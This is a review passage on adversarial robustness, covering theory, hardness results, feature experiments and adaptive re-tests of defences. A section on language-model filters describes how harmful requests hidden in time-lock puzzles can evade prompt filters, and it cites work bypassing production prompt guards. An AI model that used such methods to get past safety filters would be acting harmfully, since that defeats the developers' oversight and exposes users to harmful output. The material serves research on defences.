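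Robust learning can still require much more computation. Montasser proved that for some families, a learner that relies on a robust-training routine must run it at least 2<sup>d+1</sup> − 1 times, however many examples it has. For *d* = 20, that is more than two million runs. For many natural families, including linear classifiers, the number of runs grows only as a modest power of *d*. The results on data also concern the least favourable distribution. For particular distributions, such as the one that Schmidt and colleagues studied, robustness can still require additional examples. More importantly, both proofs assume a routine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors under attack on the training set, which adversarial training only approximates.

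### Hard tasks and cryptography

Statistical-query algorithms are a restricted class, so a stronger result would cover every efficient algorithm. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, with Lee, proved such a result by assuming that factoring large numbers is hard. In their task, however, the only known efficient robust classifier tolerates at most a fixed number of changed bits, however long the input is. Degwekar and colleagues removed this weakness in 2019 and assumed only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and nearly all of cryptography depends on them.

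Their construction uses a function with a secret key that maps any string of bits to a single bit. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can predict that bit better than chance. Each input contains a random string followed by the correct bit if the input is in class 0, or the wrong bit if it is in class 1. An error-correcting code makes it possible to recover the original after an attacker alters up to an eighth of the input. A label bit at the front gives the class, so learning is trivial when there is no attacker. An attacker can flip or erase the label bit. A classifier that contains the key can still decode the input and answer correctly, but a learner that has only examples would have to predict the function's output without the key.

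In a variant, Degwekar and colleagues replaced the keyed function with one that no efficient algorithm can compute at all. A robust classifier for that task exists, but it is too slow to run. Both tasks are hard in the typical case, and one fast attack reduces every efficient classifier or learner to guessing. But both use coded messages with a label attached to the front, so they are poor models of photographs.

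Degwekar and colleagues addressed this objection with their "win-win" theorem, which runs in the opposite direction. Suppose that a task has an efficient robust classifier that nobody can learn efficiently, and that we apply the attack to many examples of each class and collect the results in two piles, one per class. The piles differ, because the robust classifier can separate them, but no efficient learner can tell them apart. Cryptographers know how to turn two such piles into a one-way function. So either the robust classifier can be learned efficiently or the task is a new source of cryptography. Degwekar and colleagues base their optimism about photographs on this dichotomy.

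The theorem counts a task as hard only if a single fast attack defeats every efficient learner, and Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the result. In practice, attackers usually compute a separate attack for each model. If every learner can be defeated, but only by an attack computed for it, the two piles need not exist, and photographs could be hard to learn robustly without yielding any cryptography.

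### One quantifier against two

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compared the attacker's problem with the defender's directly. They studied ReLU networks, which consist of additions, multiplications by constants and the function max(*z*, 0). To attack such a network *f* at an input *x*, with budget ε, is to look for a nearby input that receives a different label:

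$$\exists\, x'\in B(x,\varepsilon):\; f(x')\neq f(x).$$

Here *B*(*x*, ε) is the ball of allowed inputs around *x*, and ∃ means "there is". To train a network robustly is to look for parameters θ that leave no such input:

$$\exists\, \theta\;\; \forall\, x'\in B(x,\varepsilon):\; f_\theta(x')=f_\theta(x).$$

The symbol ∀ means "for every". The attacker's question has one quantifier, while the defender's has two, as does the game against an opponent used to define Σ₂ᴾ.

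Marro and Lombardi turned this resemblance into a proof by using the fact that ReLU networks can compute logical formulas. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "not *a*" is 1 − *a*, and "*a* and *b*" is max(*a* + *b* − 1, 0). Suppose a network computes a formula this way and currently outputs "false". An attacker who may change all the variables can flip the output only by finding a setting that makes the formula true, which is the satisfiability problem. Attacking ReLU networks is therefore NP-complete. For training, Marro and Lombardi let the parameters stand for the player's variables and the inputs for the opponent's. Finding robust parameters is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, even if the network must be robust at only one input.

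The theorem expresses the order of play as a difference in computational difficulty, because the defender moves first and must account for every possible attack. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this difference explains why attackers keep breaking published defences. They note that in automated logic, questions with two quantifiers are much harder in practice than questions with one, and they expect robust training to be harder in the same way.

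The theorem also makes attacking hard in the worst case, but in their own experiments fast attacks did almost as well as exact ones. They ran seven fast attacks against small networks on about 2,300 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and used an exact solver to find the smallest change that would fool the network. The best fast attack's change was on average only 4.1% larger than this minimum on MNIST and 2.2% larger on CIFAR-10. If worst-case hardness is such a poor guide to the difficulty of attacking, it may be a poor guide to the difficulty of defending too.

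The networks in the proof are also unusual. The theorem does not require the trained network to be accurate, and a network that gives every input the same label is perfectly robust. Robust training is therefore hard only when the choice of network and the rules about permitted parameters exclude such easy solutions. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose the networks without considering how likely such networks are in practice. A theorem about typical training runs on photographs would be much stronger evidence, but it would need assumptions about the data that nobody knows how to justify.

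### Defences that act after the attack

If the asymmetry comes from the order of play, a defender might escape it by doing some of the work after the input arrives. Marro and Lombardi designed a defence called Counter-Attack to show this is possible. It runs an exact attack on every input. If some change within ε would alter the label, it flags the input and passes it to a slower, more robust model or to a person.

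The guarantee follows from the symmetry of distance. If an attacker moves *x* to *x*′, no further than ε away, and the label changes, then *x* is a point within ε of *x*′ with a different label, so Counter-Attack flags *x*′. To get past it, an attacker needs a larger budget and must find an input with the wrong label whose entire surrounding ball has the same wrong label. Whether such an input exists is a question of the form "there is … such that for every …", and Marro and Lombardi proved that it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Running the defence is only as hard as an ordinary attack, so the attacker now has the kind of problem the defender had before.

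Counter-Attack raises many false alarms. It would flag at least 40% of ordinary photographs if it protected Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, because attacks at 8/255 raised that network's error rate by about 40 percentage points. Exact attacks also require so much computation that Marro and Lombardi used networks with at most about 80,000 parameters. They present Counter-Attack as a proof of concept and concede that an attacker whose budget far exceeds ε could probably fool it easily.

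In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) studied how much computation a side needs to win if it commits first. Their attacker may submit any inputs, not just slightly altered ones, and their defender may flag suspicious inputs. The attacker wins if the defender gives many wrong answers and flags the attacker's inputs about as often as natural ones. They proved that for every efficiently learnable classification task, at least one side can commit first and still win if it has roughly the square of the other side's computing resources. For example, either an attacker with 10<sup>12</sup> units of computation can write inputs that fool every defender with fewer than about a million, or a defender with 10<sup>12</sup> units can publish a model that withstands every attacker with fewer than about a million.

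The proof treats the contest as a game between all small attackers and all small defenders. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the order of play in such games doesn't matter if both players can choose their strategies at random. A nearly optimal random strategy needs to mix only a few programs, and storing and running them accounts for the extra resources.

We cannot tell from the theorem which side wins on a given task, and its guarantees are modest. With one choice of constants, either the attack causes errors on 21% of inputs or there is a defence. That defence either limits the error rate to 54% or flags the attacker's inputs at a rate that differs from the normal rate by 0.1 percentage points.

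Gluch and colleagues found a different pattern for generative tasks, in which a question can have many valid answers. They constructed a task on which efficient attackers can defeat every model that the defender publishes in advance, as long as running the model takes little enough computation. A defender who computes after seeing the question can withstand these attackers, using about the square root of the computation spent on training. The proof assumes several advanced cryptographic tools, and the task was designed only to prove this result. Still, the result shows that an impossibility theorem for fixed models need not apply to systems that keep computing after they see the question. Practical versions have been less successful. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 re-test in which none of the defences that act at test time improved on fixed ones.

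### Hardness that protects the defender

Computational hardness can also hinder the attacker. Encryption with short keys depends on this, since anyone with unlimited computing power could try every key. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* applies this idea to classifiers using digital signatures. A signature is a short code that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check.

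In the constructed task, every input carries a signature, and the classifier rejects any input whose signature is invalid. An attacker who alters the content needs a new signature, and producing one would mean breaking the signature scheme. Each input also carries its own public key, protected by an error-correcting code, so substituting a different key would require changing too much of the input. An attacker with unlimited computing power could find a valid signature by trying all of them, so adversarial examples exist, but no efficient attacker can find them.

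In a related task, the classifier cannot reject inputs, and its error rate is almost zero against efficient attackers and about one half against unlimited ones. The 2019 work also contains a converse. If a classifier is safer against efficient attackers than against unlimited ones, and the data are easy to sample, then some problems in NP must be hard in the typical case, as cryptography also requires.

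Whether computational hardness can protect classifiers of photographs remains open. A camera could sign its pictures, but it would also sign a picture of a road sign with an attacker's stickers on it. There is little sign of such protection in ordinary image classifiers, since Marro and Lombardi's fast attacks came close to the optimum. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody proved in 2019 that efficient attackers succeed whenever the coordinates of the input are independent of each other and the budget limits how many of them may change.

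These results also suggest that a classifier might be safer in practice than its certificates show, because a certificate rules out every adversarial example, including those that no attacker could ever find.

### Filters for language models

Many developers pair a language model with a filter, a separate program that inspects the user's prompt or the model's answer and blocks what it classifies as harmful. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, under several cryptographic assumptions, an efficient filter does not always exist.

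The main theorem of Ball and colleagues concerns prompt filters that run significantly faster than the model. A filter usually has to be fast, because a developer who had a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use it as the model. The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are messages that anyone can seal quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computation. A model with time to open such a puzzle can recover a harmful request hidden inside, while a filter without that time cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one. Ball and colleagues proved that, for any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is a model for which this happens, so the filter cannot block the harmful prompts without blocking innocent ones too.

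| What the filter does | How powerful the filter may be | Cryptographic assumption | What the theorem requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects prompts | Significantly faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles | A model designed for the proof |
| Rejects prompts | Any efficient program | One-way functions | A model that shares a secret with the attacker |
| Rejects prompts | Any efficient program | Public-key encryption | A model with a public key that the attacker uses |
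| Rejects answers | Any efficient program, even one slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles | A model and a standard of harm, both designed for the proof |
| Rewrites prompts | An efficient program limited to certain edits | A watermark that survives those edits | A model designed for the proof |

These results cover typical prompts, not only the worst ones, and the attacks in them are efficient. Their weak point is that the model behaves in a contrived way. Ball and colleagues admit this, but reply that contrived weaknesses have often foreshadowed real ones. In 2016, for instance, an attacker stole over 60 million dollars through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had once looked like a theoretical edge case.

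*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) provides some evidence that the concern about fast filters is realistic. It reports the predicted weakness in commercial systems with unmodified models, which supports the point that a filter with fewer resources than its model will miss things. It does not establish that the cryptographic barrier applies to those systems, because a developer could give the filter more computing power, and the main theorem does not cover a filter that can do everything the model can.

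The theorem on answers covers stronger filters but depends on a more artificial premise. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates it in a notation that makes clear that the proof replaces both the original model and the original standard of harm, and that the new standard can count answers to innocent prompts as harmful. A real developer first decides what to forbid and then builds a filter for it. The theorem shows that no efficient filter exists for some standards of harm, but it does not show that a ban on bomb-making instructions is one of them. Ball and colleagues think the problem will matter more in practice as models produce answers whose consequences are hard to judge, such as a long business plan that quietly disadvantages certain customers.

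*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* concludes that safety cannot come from filters outside the model and that a system's intelligence is inseparable from its judgment. This goes further than its theorems, which rule out a filtering method that works for every possible model. A developer needs a filter for only one model, and usually has access to its parameters and some control over its training.

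Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested empirically for a floor on the rate of harmful outputs. Across several models and types of filter, the estimated rate fell as the filters received more computation, but it levelled off above zero. This pattern is consistent with a computational barrier, but it would also appear if the filters shared blind spots that more computation does not remove. In that case, a better filter could lower the floor.

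### Whether every fixed policy misses some prompt

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), the lead author of the taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the more sweeping argument that for any fixed set of rules, some prompts will evade them and make the model produce forbidden material. The argument needs no assumption about computing power. It adapts Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

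The proof considers a checker, a program that accepts a statement only when given a valid proof of it. The statement to be checked is "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a forbidden prompt and *n* is a large number. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts but only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many prompts. If the checker could accept it for some prompt, a short program could search through all forbidden prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepted one, then output that prompt. The length of this program grows only with the number of digits in *n*, so for large *n* it is shorter than *n* bits, which contradicts the accepted statement. The checker therefore cannot accept any true statement of this kind.

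The conclusion about security does not follow. The unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that output a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without knowing that length. For example, a policy might forbid every prompt containing the word "explosive". There are infinitely many such prompts, and Vassilev's theorem applies to them, but a simple text search catches every one. As written, the search in the proof even goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, which requires a program that can recognise them.

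Vassilev offers a second version of the theorem for real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length. In one of the proof's two cases, the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt, and the theorem holds only because the checker correctly fails to confirm a false statement. Vassilev notes that neither proof gives attackers a method, and recommends that developers keep searching for new adversarial prompts and updating their rules. This advice is reasonable but does not depend on the theorems.

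*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a more careful answer for filters on a model's outputs. It calls a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the model can produce any string, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can correctly classify each string as permitted or forbidden in a finite number of steps. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action is not, because a program may carry out a harmless computation first and do something harmful only if that computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a computation finishes.

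For an undecidable policy, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, and one that blocks all forbidden outputs must also block infinitely many permitted ones. Those permitted outputs can still be extremely rare, however. Amer and colleagues prove that for any distribution of outputs there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything permitted. It stores the correct verdict for each output on a finite list of common ones, and blocks everything else. If output length is limited, there are only finitely many possible outputs, so an exact filter exists for every policy. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) also states that exact evaluation is possible for finite models. But nobody could compile a list of all outputs that are a few thousand words long, so for real systems the obstacle is again the amount of computation a defence requires,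 not whether one exists.

Amer and colleagues also point out that when an attacker chooses the inputs, a low average error rate does not ensure a low expected loss, which depends on how often attackers appear, how often they succeed and how much harm each success causes. They see more promise in controlling what a system does than in judging what it writes. A monitor that sees everything a program does while it runs, and can block any step in advance, can enforce a list of forbidden actions exactly, even though no filter can always predict those actions from the program's text. Such a monitor does not help when the text itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon.

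## Experiments on why neural networks are fragile

The theorems do not rule out a robust classifier for photographs, so they do not explain why trained networks are so fragile. The cause could lie in the data, if photographs contain patterns that predict the label but are easy for an attacker to alter. It could lie in the training goal, which rewards correct answers only on unaltered images. It could also lie in the network's architecture or the solution that the training algorithm finds. A defender can change the training goal and the network but has little control over what photographs contain.

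### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to alter

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks are fragile because they rely on real but delicate patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. Suppose that there are two classes, with labels *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and that *f* averages zero over all images. The feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

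$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\, f(x)\,]\ge\rho\quad\text{for some }\rho>0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the attacker has made the worst allowed change δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered images, but small changes can make it point to the wrong class.

To test whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a class at random and made a small change, of ℓ2 length at most 0.5, that caused an ordinary network to assign the image to that class. They then labelled the altered image with that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, compared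 with 10% for guessing. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the assigned classes.

With random labels, the changes might also have added faint traces of robust features, which could explain the result. A stricter version gave each class the label of the next class, so everything a person can see in the images pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applied the relabelling test to biomedical images and reported useful non-robust features there too.

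Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. They recorded an adversarially trained network's internal representation of each training image. For each one, they then adjusted an unrelated image until the network represented it the same way, and gave the result the training image's label. This should preserve only the features that the robust network uses. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network. The table shows how networks trained on each set performed on the original test images.

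| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 of 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images made with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images made with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training thus produced a partly robust network once the non-robust features were mostly gone. The original images do not make fragility unavoidable, however, since adversarial training on them produced a much more robust network. The training goal determines whether a network uses non-robust features. Ordinary training rewards any feature that improves average accuracy, while adversarial training penalises features that an attacker can reverse. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a simple task for which a perfectly accurate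 and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds one that is accurate but fragile.

On this account, adversarial examples transfer between networks because different networks learn the same non-robust features from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with one network. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from those images.

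Non-robust features do not always help, even without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The ordinary network alone was right on 10% of the images, and the adversarially trained one alone was right on 4.3%. When fine detail was removed from the images that only the adversarially trained network had classified correctly, the ordinary network got up to 31.8% of them right. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine detail had caused those errors.

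Some of this effect probably has a simpler cause. Any two networks make partly different mistakes, and if we select images that a network gets wrong, almost any change will correct some answers. Trimming 2% from the edges of the images removed about a third of them from the group, but a similar number of new ones replaced them.

### Adversarial examples that use no such features

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that fragility may have other causes. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but were useless for training another. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call these "adversarial bugs" because they exploit flaws in one network rather than patterns in the data. Crawford and colleagues set out to measure how common they are.

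Their test uses four extra networks with the same architecture and training as the network under attack, but different random starting points. If an adversarial example alters a real pattern in the data, the other networks' outputs should change too. Crawford and colleagues measured how much the average output of the four networks changed between the original image and the adversarial one, then divided this by the typical difference in output between real images of the two classes. A score of 1 means that the four networks' average output for the altered image is like their output for a real image of the new class, and a score near 0 means that their output barely changes.

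For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 64.3% of successful adversarial examples scored below 0.1 when the budget was 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs are therefore common among very small attacks, but at 8/255, the budget most researchers use, almost all successful attacks exploit patterns that other networks also respond to.

Two further experiments support the distinction. Crawford and colleagues deliberately made adversarial examples that did not affect the other networks, then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured them slightly. About 86% were then classified correctly, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial examples. A network trained on relabelled non-transferring examples scored 11.3% on the real test set, close to guessing.

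Bugs also respond to a different remedy, sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. It cut the share of low-scoring examples at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the change needed to alter the data's own patterns stayed the same. At 8/255, the usual attack size, robust accuracy was below 1% with or without the method, so removing bugs does little to protect against such attacks.

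The test can't fully separate the data from the network, because all five networks share an architecture. A weakness that this architecture always produces would be counted as a pattern in the data. Crawford and colleagues also found evidence that the dataset alone does not determine which features a network learns. When they repeated the experiment with the "robust" images, ordinary training gave 42.2% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training gave 61.6%. A budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1.74, far more than Ilyas and colleagues tested. Most successful attacks at 8/255 again used transferable patterns, so the network had learned non-robust features from images meant to exclude them. Robust features seem to contain non-robust ones as parts, which a network can learn separately under ordinary training.

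### Causes inside the network

One possible cause of fragility inside the network is superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's internal space, and these directions overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. On natural images few features are active at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many features slightly so that their effects add up. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that this crowding is normal. For example, ResNet-18, a common image network, has to tell 1,000 ImageNet classes apart using a representation with 512 dimensions.

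Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature occurs, since networks pack rare features more tightly. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in the example they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

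Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so for ResNet-18 Gorton and Lewis could only test whether adversarial training reduces it. An indirect measure suggested that it does. If superposition is a major cause of fragility, making a network of a given size more robust reduces the number of features it can represent.

The training algorithm may also contribute to fragility. *Feature Averaging* (2024) analyses a task in which each of two classes contains several distinct groups of inputs. Gradient descent finds an accurate but fragile network that averages the features of those groups. When each group has its own label, gradient descent learns the features separately and the network becomes more robust, although other networks that fit the same labels would still be fragile. The same averaging appeared when networks learned to sort images from the ten CIFAR-10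 classes into two broader classes.

Architecture seems to matter less than the training goal. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the nearest point at which a network's answer changes, which lies on the network's decision boundary. It then repeated the search at right angles to the directions already found, for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly, and the boundary usually stayed close between these directions too, so adversarial examples fill large continuous regions around an image. Adversarial training moved the boundary further from the images and flattened it, whereas switching between two versions of the ResNet architecture had much less effect. This is further evidence that the training goal is important, though two closely related architectures are a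 narrow sample.

### The dimension of what a network recognises

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class, and not only at the surroundings of real photographs. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for class *c*:

$$\{\,x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\,\}.$$

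Here *D* is the number of values in an image (3,072 for CIFAR-10), and *p*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that the network gives to class *c* for an image *x*. To sample the set, they start from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust it to raise this probability until it passes 90%.

They measured the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially:

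$$d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where λ<sub>j</sub> is the variance of the samples along the *j*-th of *D* perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in *k* directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is *k*. The nearest-neighbour method instead compares each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour with its distance to the nearest. In a set of dimension *d*, the share of samples for which this ratio exceeds μ is μ<sup>−d</sup>. About 15% of samples exceed a ratio of 1.1 if *d* is 20, but practically none do if *d* is 500. The method gives too low a figure for high-dimensional sets unless the number of samples is enormous.

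| Set of images (CIFAR-10) | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Assigned to one class by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Assigned to one class by the most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

Salvatore and colleagues summarise the gap as 3,060 dimensions against roughly 20. This comparison mixes the two measures, but the gap is large on either one. It also appears in larger images: for an ordinary ImageNet network, the participation ratio exceeded 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, while the ratio for photographs of one class was again about 20. CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions, gave similarly high figures, and a string of random letters produced as large a set as "a photo of a bedroom".

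Because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks confidently recognise exponentially more images as cats than people do. A set that fills nearly every direction should also pass close to any given image, including pictures of dogs. They illustrate this with a toy model in which the set is a *d*-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the space of images. The expected squared distance to it from a random point is approximately

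$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\;\sqrt{\frac{d}{6}}-R_{\mathrm{eff}}\right\}^2,$$

where *R*<sub>eff</sub> is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The *D* − *d* directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent each contribute 1/6, which is the expected squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The other term is the distance left over when the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge. In their example, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

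The toy model predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, four times the longest change that a budget of 8/255 allows. Dimension also does not determine volume. When *d* equals *D*, the first term of the formula vanishes and the distance depends entirely on the ellipsoid's size.

If high dimension causes fragility, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets, and those sets should lie further from random images. Salvatore and colleagues confirmed both predictions in 18 CIFAR-10 networks, whose robust accuracy at 8/255 ranged from zero to more than 70%. The average squared distance from random images rose from almost zero for the highest-dimensional sets to about 600 for the lowest. Distances from real photographs, which they checked for one class, followed the same pattern. But the relationship is uneven. One network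 had 43.2% robust accuracy with participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, so a network can gain considerable robustness while its sets remain very high-dimensional.

Nearly all the sampled images looked like noise, but a network with 71.1% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer, from sets with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

Both sides of the dispute can use these results. After a decade of work on defences, even the most robust networks confidently classify a vast range of images that mean nothing to people, which suggests that a large problem remains. But the gap comes from the networks rather than the task. All 18 networks classify the same ten kinds of photograph in the same 3,072-dimensional space, and training alone reduced the participation ratio from about 3,060 to about 250. The photographs vary in few directions, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues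 also found that each class fills only a minute part of the space. On this evidence the advantage looks more like an artefact of current methods, though nobody knows whether any training method can close the rest of the gap.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much networks differ from people. People still recognise a cat in a photograph with faint noise added, so the set of images they recognise includes small variations in every direction. A collection of natural photographs lacks most of these variations.

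The sampling method itself also produces part of the correlation between dimension and robustness. Random noise has a participation ratio close to 3,072. If a network is so fragile that a tiny change turns noise into a confident "cat", the samples are still almost entirely noise, so their ratio has to be high. With a robust network, the search has to move further from the starting noise, so the ratio can fall further. The high ratio for ordinary networks may therefore be partly another measure of their fragility rather than an independent cause of it.

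Even a perfect measurement of dimension would not show whether dimension affects robustness, because robust networks differ from ordinary ones in many ways. Adversarial training might lower the dimension and raise robustness through separate mechanisms. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) shows how much such correlations can depend on what researchers measure. It estimated dimension from how many dimensions a random flat slice of the input space needs before it contains an image that the network assigns to the class. It too found more than 3,000 dimensions for CIFAR-10 classes, but in its networks a higher dimension went with greater robustness. It tested random noise and other image corruptions instead of adversarial attacks, so both results can be right, but low dimension cannot be a general explanation of robustness.

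A more direct test would lower the dimension without using adversarial examples and then check whether robustness improves. Nobody had trained any of the 18 networks to have lower-dimensional sets. Gorton and Lewis ran this type of experiment for superposition, but only in their small networks.

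## Re-tests of published defences against attackers who adapt

If fragility comes from the way networks are trained, some change in training or design should remove it. Researchers have proposed many such changes and usually reported good results. Other researchers then attacked these defences with methods adapted to them, and most of the reported robustness disappeared. These re-tests are the main practical evidence that the attacker's advantage is hard to remove, although a failure can also mean that a defence was weak or badly tested.

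### Detectors and hidden gradients

By 2017 no defence could reliably classify adversarial examples correctly, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six of them performed much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was present. An attacker who knew how each detector worked evaded all ten. Against that attacker, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

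Two of the detectors were neural networks trained to recognise adversarial examples. On MNIST digits, they caught about 98% of attacks not designed to evade them. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks to evade the detectors, every attack succeeded, and the changes to the images had to be only about 10% larger on average. On CIFAR-10, the increase was below 5%. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the traits these detectors looked for are not intrinsic to adversarial examples. Ordinary attacks produce these traits because they aren't designed to avoid them.

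A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, but without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for making the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Some contained a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some ran a chain of computations so long that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control.

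Attacks designed to get around these obstacles cut accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences. The seventh, which protected a classifier of handwritten digits, kept 55%. The two defences that did not hide gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The network from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, close to the 46% they had reported. The other kept 15% at half that budget.

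Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a model scored well because the attack searched poorly rather than because the model is robust. One sign is that a one-step attack beats a many-step attack. Another is that an attacker who sees only the model's outputs beats one who sees the whole model. A third is that an attack sometimes fails even when it can change the picture without limit, since it could then replace the picture altogether.

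### Better tests, same outcome

A weak attack makes robust accuracy look too high, and authors who have spent months on a defence find it hard to see its flaws. In 2019 nine researchers, including Carlini, Athalye, Goodfellow and Mądry, published guidelines for testing defences in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They asked authors to state a threat model precise enough that an experiment could disprove their claim of robustness, and then to try as hard as possible to break their own defence.

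The guidelines require testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a secret, as users of a cipher keep a key, but only if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because researchers tuned those attacks against earlier defences. The guidelines also apply to attackers. Someone who fools a model with a change larger than the defence's stated limit has learned something useful but has not broken the defence.

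Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented every one. In most cases, the attacks reduced accuracy to that of a baseline model without the defence. The team contacted the researchers behind all 13, and all but one group, which did not reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

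The new attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than those the defences' authors had tried. Many authors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own. Others had designed their attack to maximise a quantity that was a poor measure of success, so even a perfect search could fail. Several had combined their defence with adversarial training and produced a network less robust than adversarial training alone would have given.

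Tramèr and colleagues called the problem methodological rather than technical. They did not dismiss the ideas behind the 13 defences, since some version of them might still help. They found that no single strategy would have broken all 13, and concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. A trustworthy test therefore takes a lot of work, because someone has to study each defence separately.

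### What survived

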